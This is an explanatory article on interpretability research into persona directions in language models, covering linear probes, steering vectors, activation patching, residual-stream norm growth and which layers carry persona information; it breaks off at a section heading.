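# Which layers of a language model carry its persona: probing, steering and where character is computed

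## What are persona directions, probes and layers in a transformer?

A persona is the consistent traits, role or outlook that a language model shows in its responses, such as those of a flatterer, a pirate, a malicious adviser, or the polite helper that chat models play by default. A persona direction is a vector along which the model's internal activity differs when it takes on a particular persona. Researchers compute these vectors from recorded activity and use them to detect which persona is present, for instance to notice when a chatbot has slipped out of its usual character in a long conversation. They can also change the persona by adding the vector to the model's internal activity while it generates text.

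Both uses require choosing a layer. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer has its own version of the direction. A result at one layer may not hold at another. Researchers can also compare layers to investigate where in the network a character is computed.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes that list through its layers one after another. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, while Qwen2.5 7B, from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers (Raj 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*). After the last layer, the network converts the list into a probability for every token in its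 vocabulary. The software samples one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head combines information from that token and the ones before it, using weights it assigns to each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as moving information, with the head reading from one token's vector and writing to another's. The second part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately.

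Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. The running vector, one for every token, is the residual stream. Write hₗ for a token's residual stream after l layers, with h₀ as the embedding. Layer l then updates it in two steps:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(Norm(hₗ₋₁))

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(Norm(h′ₗ))

Norm rescales a copy of the stream's vector to a standard length before the attention or MLP part uses it, leaving the stream itself unchanged. The attention term also depends on the streams of earlier tokens, which the formula leaves out. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) gives equivalent equations for the Qwen2.5 models and adds the final step, in which the network normalizes the last state of the stream, multiplies it by an output matrix and turns the result into probabilities.

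The final state is the sum of the embedding and every attention and MLP output. Each term affects the final state directly, as part of that sum, and indirectly, through later layers that take it as input. Because layers only add to the stream, what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this by reading a component and writing back its negative. A component that a researcher finds at layer 20 may therefore have been written at layer 19 or as early as layer 3.

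Information moves less freely between tokens. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) treat the forward pass as a system in which depth acts as time and, for any one token, the others are an outside input that arrives only through attention. Suppose a prompt tells a model to talk like a pirate. Fifty words into the answer, each new token starts from its own embedding, which holds nothing about pirates beyond what the word itself conveys. Attention heads have to bring in the rest from the prompt or from earlier parts of the answer.

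The same restriction applies to anything a researcher changes. A change made after layer l at one token can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above l, or through the text, since it can alter which word is sampled and then fed back into the bottom of the stack as a new embedding. If the sampled words stayed the same, layers 1 to l would compute exactly what they did before, at every token.

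### Extracting a direction, reading it and changing it

The usual way to get a persona direction is the difference in means. Researchers collect activity from responses that show the trait and from responses that do not, average each group and subtract:

vₗ = (mean of hₗ with the trait) − (mean of hₗ without it)

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version of this recipe, with five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt in each pair induces a trait such as sycophancy and the other suppresses it. Twenty questions under each of the ten prompts give 200 responses, and the residual stream is averaged over the tokens of each response. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter. A second language model, the judge, gives each response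 one score from 0 to 100 for how well it expresses the intended persona and another for coherence, and only responses above 50 on both count towards the means.

The calculation runs separately at each layer, so a 28-layer model yields 28 vectors for sycophancy. They are not independent of one another. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so if every layer uses the same responses and the same tokens,

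vₗ = vₗ₋₁ + (difference in mean attention output at layer l) + (difference in mean MLP output at layer l).

The direction at any layer is the direction one layer down plus whatever that layer contributed.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as "sycophantic" or "neutral", from the activity at one layer. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and converts it into a probability:

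p = σ(w · hₗ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training chooses the weights w and the offset b to fit labelled examples, and the researcher then measures accuracy on examples not used in training. Training one probe per layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. High accuracy shows that the label can be recovered from the activity, but does not show that the network uses it, as Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) stress in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*.

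The weights w also define a direction, usually slightly different from v. The difference in means doesn't account for how much activity varies within each group, whereas a trained probe gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. If the variation were the same in every dimension, the best w would be parallel to v.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the stream during generation:

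h′ₗ = hₗ + αvₗ

A positive α is meant to strengthen the trait and a negative α to weaken it. Izawa and colleagues add the vector at all response tokens, while Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, add it at every token, including the prompt. Adding any large enough vector will change the output somehow, so careful studies repeat the test with a random vector of equal length and with a vector computed from the same responses after shuffling their labels. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran both controls and found that the real persona vectors changed the trait score three to ten times as much as the control vectors did.

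Activation patching asks a different causal question, and it needs two runs of the model. The researcher takes activity from a donor run, say one with the pirate prompt, and substitutes it at the same place in a recipient run without that prompt:

hₗ(recipient) ← hₗ(donor)

The layers above then continue from the substituted vector. If the model now answers like a pirate, the activity at that layer and token was enough to transfer the persona. A common score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the substitution closes, (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient), for some measure of the output. Patching can also replace less than the whole stream, such as one head's output or only the component along a direction. Ablation removes a component to test whether the behaviour needs it. Kumar and colleagues set the component to its average value, while other studies delete it, which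 for a direction v̂ of length 1 means replacing h with h − (h · v̂)v̂. Patching has an advantage over steering because the values it inserts come from the network's own activity on another input, whereas steering with a large α can push the stream to values that no ordinary text would produce.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had two numbers instead of thousands. Two sycophantic responses give the vectors (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two neutral ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0). The group means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so the difference in means is v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

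Suppose a new activation is h = (2, 1). Its projection onto v̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The sycophantic mean projects to 6.4 and the neutral mean to 1.4, and the midpoint, 3.9, can serve as a threshold. The new activation falls below it, so it counts as neutral. In the probe's notation, w is (0.6, 0.8), b is −3.9 and the score is −1.9.

Steering with α = 0.5 adds (1.5, 2) and moves the activation to (3.5, 3). The projection is now 4.5, above the threshold, so the same classifier labels it sycophantic. The projection had to rise because the same vector is used for both steering and classification. Whether the generated text becomes sycophantic depends on how the layers after l process the changed activation, so steering studies score the responses themselves, usually with a judge model.

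### Why raw distances at different layers are not comparable

Steering in the example also doubled the length of the vector, from 2.2 to 4.6. In real networks the residual stream usually lengthens with depth without any help. When a layer adds an output u to a stream h, the new squared length is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h · u + ‖u‖².

The stream gets longer unless u points far enough against h for the middle term to outweigh the last one. Layer outputs often point partly in the same direction as the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) treats this as natural because each layer takes the stream as its input.

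The growth can be large. In Llama 3.1 8B, Kumar and colleagues measured a mean length 8.8 times as large at layer 28 as at layer 4, or a little over 9 percent growth per layer. The length grew 3.1-fold in GPT-J and 3.7-fold in Pythia 6.9B, two older open models, over comparable stretches of layers. Dhor and Chen found factors of 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.5 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) report roughly exponential growth in every model they tested, though the rate differed even within one model family.

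The gap between two persona means may grow from 5 units at an early layer to 20 at a late one only because the stream is longer there. To compare layers, researchers divide the gap by the typical length of the stream at that layer or, as Cohen's d does, by the spread within each group, since both grow with the stream. Steering needs the same correction because adding a vector of fixed length changes a longer stream proportionally less. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore write the added term as c · μₗ · v̂ₗ, where μₗ is the average length of the stream at layer l. With c = 0.5, the added vector is half the stream's average length.

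Dividing a vector by its length could discard information. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, with seven models and datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes on vectors rescaled to length 1 did almost as well as probes on the raw vectors, and probes given only the length stayed near chance. None of those datasets concerns a persona, though it would be surprising if personas behaved very differently.

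### Four things that studies call a persona

Moskvoretskii and colleagues point out that "persona" has no precise definition in this literature and that papers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". The word refers to at least four different things, and studies record them at different tokens.

The most literal kind of persona is a role named in the prompt. Lu and colleagues tested 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, using five system prompts and 240 questions for each, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Models do not always adopt the role they are given, so a judge sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play (the model shows some attributes of the role but still identifies as an AI) and none. Researchers studying the instruction itself can record activity at the last prompt token, where attention can draw on the whole prompt and the answer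 has not begun. Lu and colleagues wanted to measure the model while it played the role, so they discarded responses that did not express the role sufficiently and averaged activity over all response tokens.

A model can also express a trait, such as sycophancy or malice, without being instructed to. The standard way to measure an expressed trait is to average activations over the response tokens, as Izawa and colleagues do for all six of their traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour. But malicious answers use different words from kind ones, so a difference in means over the response will pick up some of that vocabulary along with the disposition. Raj avoids long responses by giving the model a question with one of two opposing answers already attached and measuring at the token that carries the answer.

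A text can also describe a persona that the model only has to process and need not adopt. Moskvoretskii and colleagues come close to this case because they study base models, which can continue a text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Their prompts describe a man, Alex, who means to cause harm, and then begin a sentence about what he would do if he found a neighbour's wallet. They still average over the words that the model generates. When a study gives the model a finished text and asks for no continuation, there are no generated words to average over. The natural place to measure is then the end of the sentence, where attention can first draw on all of it.

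The last is the default Assistant, the character that chat models present when nobody asks for another. Lu and colleagues recorded it with the same 240 questions they used for the roles, under four bland system prompts such as "Respond as yourself" and once with no system prompt. They again averaged over the response tokens.

Token position can affect the measurements independently of the persona. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt tends to have an abnormally long vector. Aparin and Gaintseva found that three quarters of the way through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, vector lengths varied by about 8 percent of their mean at the last prompt token, but by 140 percent across all prompt tokens. An average that includes the first token can therefore mostly reflect that token.

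### Layer numbers and normalized depth

Models differ in how many layers they have, so a layer number alone doesn't show how deep in the model a layer is. Aparin and Gaintseva steer every model at three quarters of its depth, which is layer 12 in Llama-3.2-1B, layer 24 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 60 in Llama-3.1-70B. Normalized depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers, so layer 20 of 28 has a normalized depth of 0.71.

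Papers number layers differently. Some start from 1, so "layer 20" is the twentieth layer. Others start from 0, so "layer 20" is the twenty-first layer, and in a 28-layer network its output is at a relative depth of 21/28, or 0.75. Raj counts from 0 and divides by the number of layers minus one, which puts the first layer at 0, the last at 1 and layer 20 of 28 at 0.74. Notation for the states of the stream also varies. Dhor and Chen number them from 0, the embedding, to L, the output of the last layer, so a 28-layer network has 29 states. Izawa and colleagues write hₗ for the vector that enters layer l, so the output of layer 20 is h₂₁.

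These differences come to about 0.04 in a 28-layer model. That is too small to matter for a claim about the middle third of a network, but enough to put two papers one layer apart when both name a single layer. Layers at the same normalized depth also may not do the same work in models of different sizes. The halfway point of a 16-layer model, for example, may differ in function from that of an 80-layer one.

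## At which layers can a probe tell which persona is present?

A linear probe can usually identify an instructed persona by the middle of the network, and it can still do so at the last layer. In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) used such probes and concluded that models encode personality mainly in their middle and upper layers. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) instead measured distances between groups of activations and placed personas in the final third of the layers. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a probe's score stops rising once the probe makes no errors, whereas raw distances keep growing as the residual stream vectors get longer in later layers.

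### Probes for three instructed traits

Ju and colleagues tested eleven open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They used three of the Big Five personality traits: agreeableness, extraversion and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and irritability). Each prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant with one of these traits and asked its opinion of a topic, such as the Venetian island of Murano. Combining 1,600 topics with the three traits gave 4,800 prompts. They trained the probes on 70 percent of the prompts and tested them on the rest.

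Ju and colleagues took their recordings at the last token of the input, before the model had generated any of its answer. (They call this the final output token in their method section, but specify the last input token in both their diagram and appendix.) They trained a separate linear classifier at each layer to predict which trait the prompt had named.

A probe that gives the right trait a probability of 0.6 can have the same accuracy as one that gives it 0.99. Ju and colleagues therefore used V-information, which depends on the probability the probe gives the right answer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced the measure, and Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, used it to compare how hard different datasets are for a given model.

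Ordinary mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, assumes unlimited computation. Encrypting a set of sentences leaves their mutual information with a set of sentiment labels unchanged, even though a classifier will now find the labels much harder to predict. V-information counts only what a chosen family of functions, V, can extract. Here V is the family of linear classifiers, hₗ is the activity at layer l and Y is the trait named in the prompt:

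H_V(Y) = inf E(−log f(Y | ∅))

H_V(Y | hₗ) = inf E(−log f(Y | hₗ))

I_V(hₗ → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | hₗ)

In the second line, f(Y | hₗ) is the probability that classifier f assigns to the correct trait when it receives hₗ. E is the average over examples, and inf is the lowest average any classifier in the family can reach. ∅ is an input that carries no information, for which Ju and colleagues used a vector of zeros. V-information is therefore the drop in the classifier's average loss when it receives the activity hₗ instead of ∅.

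Further processing cannot add mutual information, but Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that it can add V-information, as decrypting a text does. V-information may therefore rise from one layer to the next because attention has brought more information about the trait to the last token, or because the layer has rearranged information already there into a form that a linear classifier can use.

### Why the later layers all score the same

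V-information is the average loss of a classifier that gets no input minus the average loss of the probe. With three equally common traits, the classifier can do no better than give each a probability of one third, for a loss of −ln(1/3) = ln 3, about 1.0986. A perfect probe has a loss of zero, so V-information can in theory be at most 1.0986. A probe that always gave the right trait a probability of 0.9 would score 1.0986 − 0.1054 = 0.993.

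The table gives Ju and colleagues' averages for blocks of four layers, rounded to three decimals. It covers the four models they tested both before and after instruction tuning (the training that turns a base model into a chat model). Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | 0 to 3 | 4 to 7 | 8 to 11 | 12 to 15 | 16 to 19 | 20 to 23 | 24 to 27 | 28 to 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.417 | 0.881 | 1.044 | 1.098 | 1.100 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
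| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.406 | 0.917 | 1.003 | 1.079 | 1.081 | 1.083 | 1.081 | 1.089 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.452 | 0.873 | 1.014 | 1.088 | 1.096 | 1.097 | 1.097 | 1.096 |
| Llama 2 7B base | 0.333 | 0.982 | 1.049 | 1.080 | 1.086 | 1.080 | 1.080 | 1.089 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.566 | 0.931 | 1.042 | 1.081 | 1.097 | 1.098 | 1.098 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | 0.503 | 0.976 | 0.920 | 0.916 | 1.008 | 1.075 | 1.074 | – |
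| InternLM 7B Chat | 0.317 | 0.919 | 1.031 | 1.036 | 1.020 | 1.052 | 1.055 | 1.047 |
| InternLM 7B base | 0.346 | 0.924 | 1.006 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 1.029 | 1.074 | 1.083 |

The scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are easier to interpret as probabilities. Subtracting a score from ln 3 gives the remaining loss, and e raised to minus that loss is the geometric mean of the probabilities the probe gives to the right trait. This mean is 0.51 in layers 0–3, compared with 0.33 for guessing. It rises to 0.80 in layers 4–7 and 0.95 in layers 8–11, and exceeds 0.999 in layers 12–15, at normalized depths of 0.41 to 0.50.

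The score has no room to rise across layers 12 to 31. These layers may well differ in how clearly they represent the three traits, but the test was too easy to show it. It had only three classes, and every prompt named its trait, so a probe might only need to detect that information about the name had reached the last token. Ranking these layers would require a harder task, such as one with many more traits or with prompts that convey a trait without naming it.

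The score for layers 16–19, 1.0999 before rounding, is slightly above the theoretical maximum of ln 3, which is possible because both terms in the score are estimated from a finite set of examples. For example, if the proportions of the three traits differ slightly between the training and test sets, the loss of the classifier that receives no input can slightly exceed ln 3. Differences of a thousandth between the later blocks are therefore not meaningful.

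The paper's formulas use base-2 logarithms, but its scores fit natural logarithms. In base 2, the maximum score would be log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits, and a score of 1.0986 (ln 3) would mean that the probe typically gave the right trait a probability of only 0.71. Llama's scores level off within about a thousandth of ln 3 in five consecutive blocks, which would be a strange coincidence if the logarithms were base 2. The base does not affect the shape of the curve.

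Some of the other models score far enough below the ceiling for their layers to be ranked, and the best layers differ between models. GPT-J, an older base model with 28 layers, improves up to its last four layers, where it scores 1.068. Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama, peaks at 1.083 in layers 16–19 and then falls slightly to 1.078 by the end. InternLM 7B Chat peaks at 1.055 in layers 24–27.

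In their summary, Ju and colleagues use "middle" for the layers where the curve climbs fastest, which they put at roughly layers 5 to 12. In a 32-layer model, that is a normalized depth of about 0.2 to 0.4, which many readers would call early-to-middle. Other persona studies also use "middle" for much deeper layers, around 0.7.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Ju and colleagues report that instruction tuning raises V-information by 1 to 3 percent in the middle and upper layers of most models. The Llama pairs, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version, roughly match this from layer 12 on. The Qwen pair does not, because the base model's V-information drops from 0.976 in layers 4–7 to 0.916 in layers 12–15 before recovering. The instruction-tuned version is therefore 18 percent higher in layers 12–15, but only 2 percent higher in the last eight layers. In the InternLM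 pair, the base model ends with higher V-information. In layers 4–7, the base model has higher V-information in all four pairs.

The ceiling affects this comparison too, because both models' scores are close to perfect in some layers. In layers 12–15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe typically gives the right trait a probability of 0.98 in the base model and more than 0.999 in the instruction-tuned one. The published averages have no margins of error. The four pairs support, at most, the claim that instruction tuning often makes the trait somewhat easier to read at the last token from about a third of the way up. That would not be surprising, since the prompt is an instruction and the base models have not been trained to follow instructions.

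### Distances between statements

Cintas and colleagues used a wider range of personas and no instructions. They took 14 sets of statements that a language model had written and labelled. Five sets cover the Big Five traits, five cover ethical theories (virtue ethics, cultural relativism, deontology, utilitarianism and moral nihilism), and four cover political positions (conservative, liberal, opposed to immigration and opposed to LGBTQ rights). Each set has 300 statements that match the persona and 300 that do not. For agreeableness, a matching statement recommends treating everyone with kindness, and a non-matching one has the speaker rudely insisting on their own way.

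Cintas and colleagues ran the statements through three 32-layer models, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Granite 7B Instruct, without assigning a role or asking a question. They recorded each layer's vector at the last token of each statement. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and compared 100 matching with 100 non-matching statements in that reduced space.

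In all three models the distance between the centres of the two groups was largest in layers 20–31, and the "final third" in the paper's conclusion refers to these layers. Cintas and colleagues also calculated three scores that compare the gap between the groups with the spread inside them. The best known is the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own group and b its average distance to the points in the other group. Its silhouette is

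s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score is the average over all points. It runs from −1 to 1, with values near 0 when the groups overlap. The Calinski–Harabasz score divides the dispersion between groups by the dispersion within them, using squared distances, and higher is better. The Davies–Bouldin score divides the spread of the groups by the distance between them, and lower is better.

These are the results for agreeableness at the only two layers for which the paper tabulates all four measures. Layer 31 is the last.

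| Model | Layer | Centre distance | Silhouette | Calinski–Harabasz | Davies–Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 0.403 | 0.500 | 340.6 | 0.731 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31 | 27.57 | 0.792 | 3264.5 | 0.326 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0.110 | 0.370 | 176.5 | 0.690 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 5.403 | 0.251 | 164.1 | 1.743 |
| Granite 7B | 1 | 0.287 | 0.420 | 210.7 | 0.925 |
| Granite 7B | 31 | 17.62 | 0.611 | 969.0 | 0.605 |

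### What is left after correcting for longer vectors

Of the four measures, only the centre distance grows when every vector gets longer by the same factor. The factor cancels in the silhouette, Calinski–Harabasz and Davies–Bouldin scores and in Cohen's d, because each is a ratio. A linear probe can compensate with smaller weights.

In Llama 3 the centre distance for agreeableness grows 68-fold between layers 1 and 31. In the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, Kumar and colleagues found that vectors lengthened by a little over 9 percent per layer, which would imply about 15-fold growth over 30 layers. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates to the first and last layers and comes from other text. The scores in the table give a better correction because they use the same statements. By the Davies–Bouldin score, the gap relative to the spread grew 2.2-fold. Taking the square root of the Calinski–Harabasz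 ratio, to undo the squaring, gives 3.1-fold. The silhouette scores show a similar increase, from 0.500 to 0.792. At 0.500 a point is twice as far from the other group as from its own, and at 0.792 it is nearly five times as far.

Most of the 68-fold growth therefore comes from the general expansion of the activations, and a two- to threefold improvement remains. The expansion also affects which layer shows the largest distance. If a persona's separation relative to vector length stopped changing at layer 10, 9 percent growth in vector length per layer would still make the raw distance at layer 31 about 2.6 times that at layer 20. Almost any feature that persists through the network would then appear strongest in the final third.

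A larger raw gap of this kind has little effect on what the network computes. Each layer normalizes its input first, so its computation depends far more on the input vector's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains. If two groups of vectors move apart only because all the vectors have lengthened, the next layer's normalized input is nearly the same as before.

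After the correction, the three models no longer agree. In Llama 3, the silhouette score rises for all 14 personas, from 0.50–0.69 at layer 1 to 0.77–0.82 at layer 31. In Mistral, it falls for all 14, and the Davies–Bouldin score worsens for all 14, even though the raw distance for agreeableness grows 49-fold. In Granite, the silhouette score rises to about 0.6 for nine personas. For the other five, it jumps to 0.99 or higher, with centre distances between 2,000 and 28,000, compared with 16 to 19 for the other nine. The distance for liberalism is about two hundred times that for opposition to immigration, probably because some tokens have abnormally long vectors rather than because Granite represents liberalism that much more distinctly.

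The silhouette scores at layer 1 are also suspect. Cintas and colleagues used Deep Scan, a method that searches for statements and activation values that stand out from a reference set. At layer 31 of Llama 3, it found agreeable statements with a precision of 0.997 and a recall of 0.998, so nearly everything it flagged was correct and it missed almost nothing. At layer 1, precision was 0.51 and recall was 0.25. Two groups with a silhouette score of 0.5 should be much easier to tell apart. Either Deep Scan misses a difference that a trained probe would catch, or the early silhouette scores are too high. If they are too high, the real improvement in Llama is steeper than it appears in the table, and Mistral's decline may not be real. In PCA plots for one Mistral persona, the separation seemed better to Cintas and colleagues in later layers.

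Llama 3 still separates matching from non-matching statements better at its last layer than near its first, even when the separation is measured relative to the spread. A comparison of two layers cannot show where between them the separation peaks or levels off.

The Deep Scan results also show that a persona is easier to detect than to tell from similar ones. At the last layer of Llama 3, the method picked out agreeable statements with 0.997 precision when they were mixed with disagreeable ones, but precision fell to 0.42 when Cintas and colleagues mixed them with statements matching the other four personality traits. Precision was much higher for neuroticism against the other traits (0.90) and for moral nihilism against the other ethical theories (0.96). Deep Scan has no labels to learn from, so a probe trained on labelled examples of every class would probably do better.

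### Visible clusters and readable labels

A measure that ignores vector length can still give a different result from a probe. PCA keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. If sentence length or topic causes more variation at some layer than the persona does, the persona will be weak or missing in the reduced space, though a probe could still find it along a direction with less variation.

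In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano. They then gave the model the resulting self-descriptions, asked it unrelated questions and fitted a linear regression from its activations to the trait scores. At layer 18, the directions of greatest variation at the last prompt token were almost perpendicular to the regression directions. A plot along the directions of greatest variation would therefore have shown almost nothing about personality, even though the regression predicted it.

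Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, found that probe accuracy and silhouette scores diverged with depth. They gave seven instruction-tuned models the 60 short statements of a standard personality questionnaire and asked which Big Five dimension each belongs to. In both large and small models, probes at the final token reached high accuracy by a normalized depth of about 0.2 and stayed there to the end. The silhouette scores tended to fall in the later layers. Harada and Hamada computed these scores after reducing the activations to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together and can distort larger distances. The five groups mixed together in this projection but remained linearly separable in the full space.

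Cintas and colleagues saw silhouette scores rise in one of those models, Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used PCA and sorted statements by whether they fit a persona, while Harada and Hamada used UMAP and sorted statements by topic. Silhouette scores computed after dimensionality reduction evidently depend a good deal on the reduction method and the labels. The probe result is also limited by its sample of only 60 statements, each worth 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, and a probe may be able to classify many of them by vocabulary alone.

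Clusters of opposed traits seem to become visible later than the first readable signal. *DPN-LE* (2026) plots the activity inside the MLPs for responses high and low in each Big Five trait. The two groups separate from layer 12 in Llama 3 8B and layer 14 in Qwen2.5 7B, counting from 0 (normalized depths of 0.41 and 0.54), and the separation grows in deeper layers. The plots show what each MLP computes, not the accumulated residual stream, so the steady growth of the stream's norm does not directly explain the trend, although MLP activity can also grow with depth.

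### Where trait relations best match human judgements

A probe tests whether one label is readable. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, instead asked at which layer the relations among many traits most resemble those that people perceive. For instance, people who rate a fictional character as warm also tend to rate the character as forgiving, so they asked whether a model's directions for warmth and forgiveness point the same way.

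The human data come from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers placed fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Geng and colleagues computed how strongly each pair of scales correlates across about 2,000 characters. The resulting table is very stable. Tables built from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at 0.998.

Geng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Each prompt gave the model a character with a trait from one end of a scale, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning, and described a situation to respond to. Ten situations, five characters and three attempts gave 150 responses for each end. A judge model filtered out responses that did not clearly express the trait. For each of 385 scales, Geng and colleagues then computed a direction as the difference between the two ends' mean activations over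 the response tokens. They correlated every pair of directions and compared the 73,920 correlations with the matching entries in the human table.

In the layer sweep, the correlation between the two tables peaked at 0.765 at layer 20, a normalized depth of 0.71. The peak was at the same layer whether the prompts named a character, a trait or both. Removing pairs of near-synonyms, which a model could get right just by knowing synonyms, lowered the correlation only to 0.708. Correlations ignore vector length, so the growth of the residual stream cannot produce this peak.

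Geng and colleagues used the human ratings to pick the characters for each trait, which could inflate the match by putting some human judgement into the model's prompts. On the 220 scales for which they could compare all three kinds of prompt, the correlation was 0.635 when the prompt named only the trait and 0.775 when it named both character and trait, so most of the match remains without the characters. The resemblance was greatest at layer 20, but the correlation was well above chance at every layer they evaluated, so recognizable trait relations exist at other depths too. The layer sweep covers only one model.

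Political personas change the relations among concepts at a similar depth. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters to respond as an American liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and recorded activations at the last prompt token for more than 9,000 common words. In Llama 3.1 8B with no persona, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" was almost uncorrelated with its position between "good" and "bad" (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" also tended to be closer to "good", with a correlation of 0.75. Under the conservative persona, the correlation reversed to −0.79.

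Kozlowski and colleagues sampled every fourth layer and found that patterns consistent with the persona formed only after half the network's depth. At three quarters of the depth, the differences between the two personas were very similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. These measurements also use angles, not length. They capture how the persona rearranges other concepts, an effect that can appear in later layers than the information about which persona the prompt asked for.

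### How much of the conflict comes from the measure, the token and the task

The choice of measure explains most of the gap between "middle" and "final third". Harada and Hamada and Cintas and colleagues both used Llama 3 8B Instruct, gave it short statements to read and recorded a final token. Yet the probes levelled off at a depth of about 0.2, while the raw distances were largest beyond 0.65. The experiments also differ in their labels and prompts, but longer vectors and the removal of low-variance directions are enough to produce such a discrepancy. Ju and colleagues' curve is also compatible with late growth, because their probes could identify a trait perfectly at 0.45 and the groups could continue to move apart without changing the score.

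Token position probably contributes less, at least between the two studies from 2025, since both recorded a last token. Ju and colleagues used the last token of a prompt that the model was about to answer, and Cintas and colleagues used the last token of a bare statement. Within single studies, position seems to change the strength of the signal more than its pattern. At layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, Kozlowski and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of persona differences when they averaged over all tokens outside the system prompt as at the last token (a correlation of 0.95), but the averaged differences were only about half as large. Frising and Balcells found that directions for the same trait aligned reasonably well across the last prompt token, the whole prompt and the response. Neither comparison shows at which depth the signal peaks, so position could still shift that depth. In particular,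 averages over response tokens include the embeddings of the words the model has just produced, which can reveal a trait even at the lowest layers.

Harada and Hamada offer a third explanation, the difference between reading about a persona and enacting one. In their view, the cues for categorizing a statement are available early, while the signals for responding in character depend more on later layers. They cite Ju and colleagues and Cintas and colleagues as evidence for the later signals. But Cintas and colleagues' models only read statements, like Harada and Hamada's, so enactment cannot explain why Cintas and colleagues' results point to the final third of layers. The explanation fits Ju and colleagues' results better, since their models were about to answer in character and the probes peaked later, at a depth of 0.4 to 0.5. Even there the difference is modest, since the probe already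 gave the right trait a typical probability of 0.80 in layers 4–7 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which end at a depth of 0.25.

The two studies of relations among concepts, in which models had to play a part or were about to, give the explanation more support. Both found the effect past the model's midpoint, using measures that ignore vector length. But neither ran the same layer sweep on a model that was only reading, so the later depth may come from measuring relations rather than from enactment. Geng and colleagues did test their layer-20 directions, built from in-character responses, on a model reading quotations from 256 characters who had not appeared in the prompts. The trait profiles correlated with human ratings of the same characters at a median of 0.33 across all 385 scales. The correlation was positive for 95 percent of the characters, though loose, partly because how a character talks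 can differ from what the character is like. At that depth, the model's activity while reading a character's words partly resembles its activity while playing a character.

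## At which layers does steering change a persona most?

Steering usually changes a persona most when researchers add a steering vector about 40% to 70% of the way through the network. The best layer within that range depends on the model, the trait and how the study measures success. One sweep found some of its strongest effects much earlier, at about 20%. Steering loses much of its effect in the late layers, even though a linear probe can still identify an instructed trait at the last layer.

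### Where the common default layers came from

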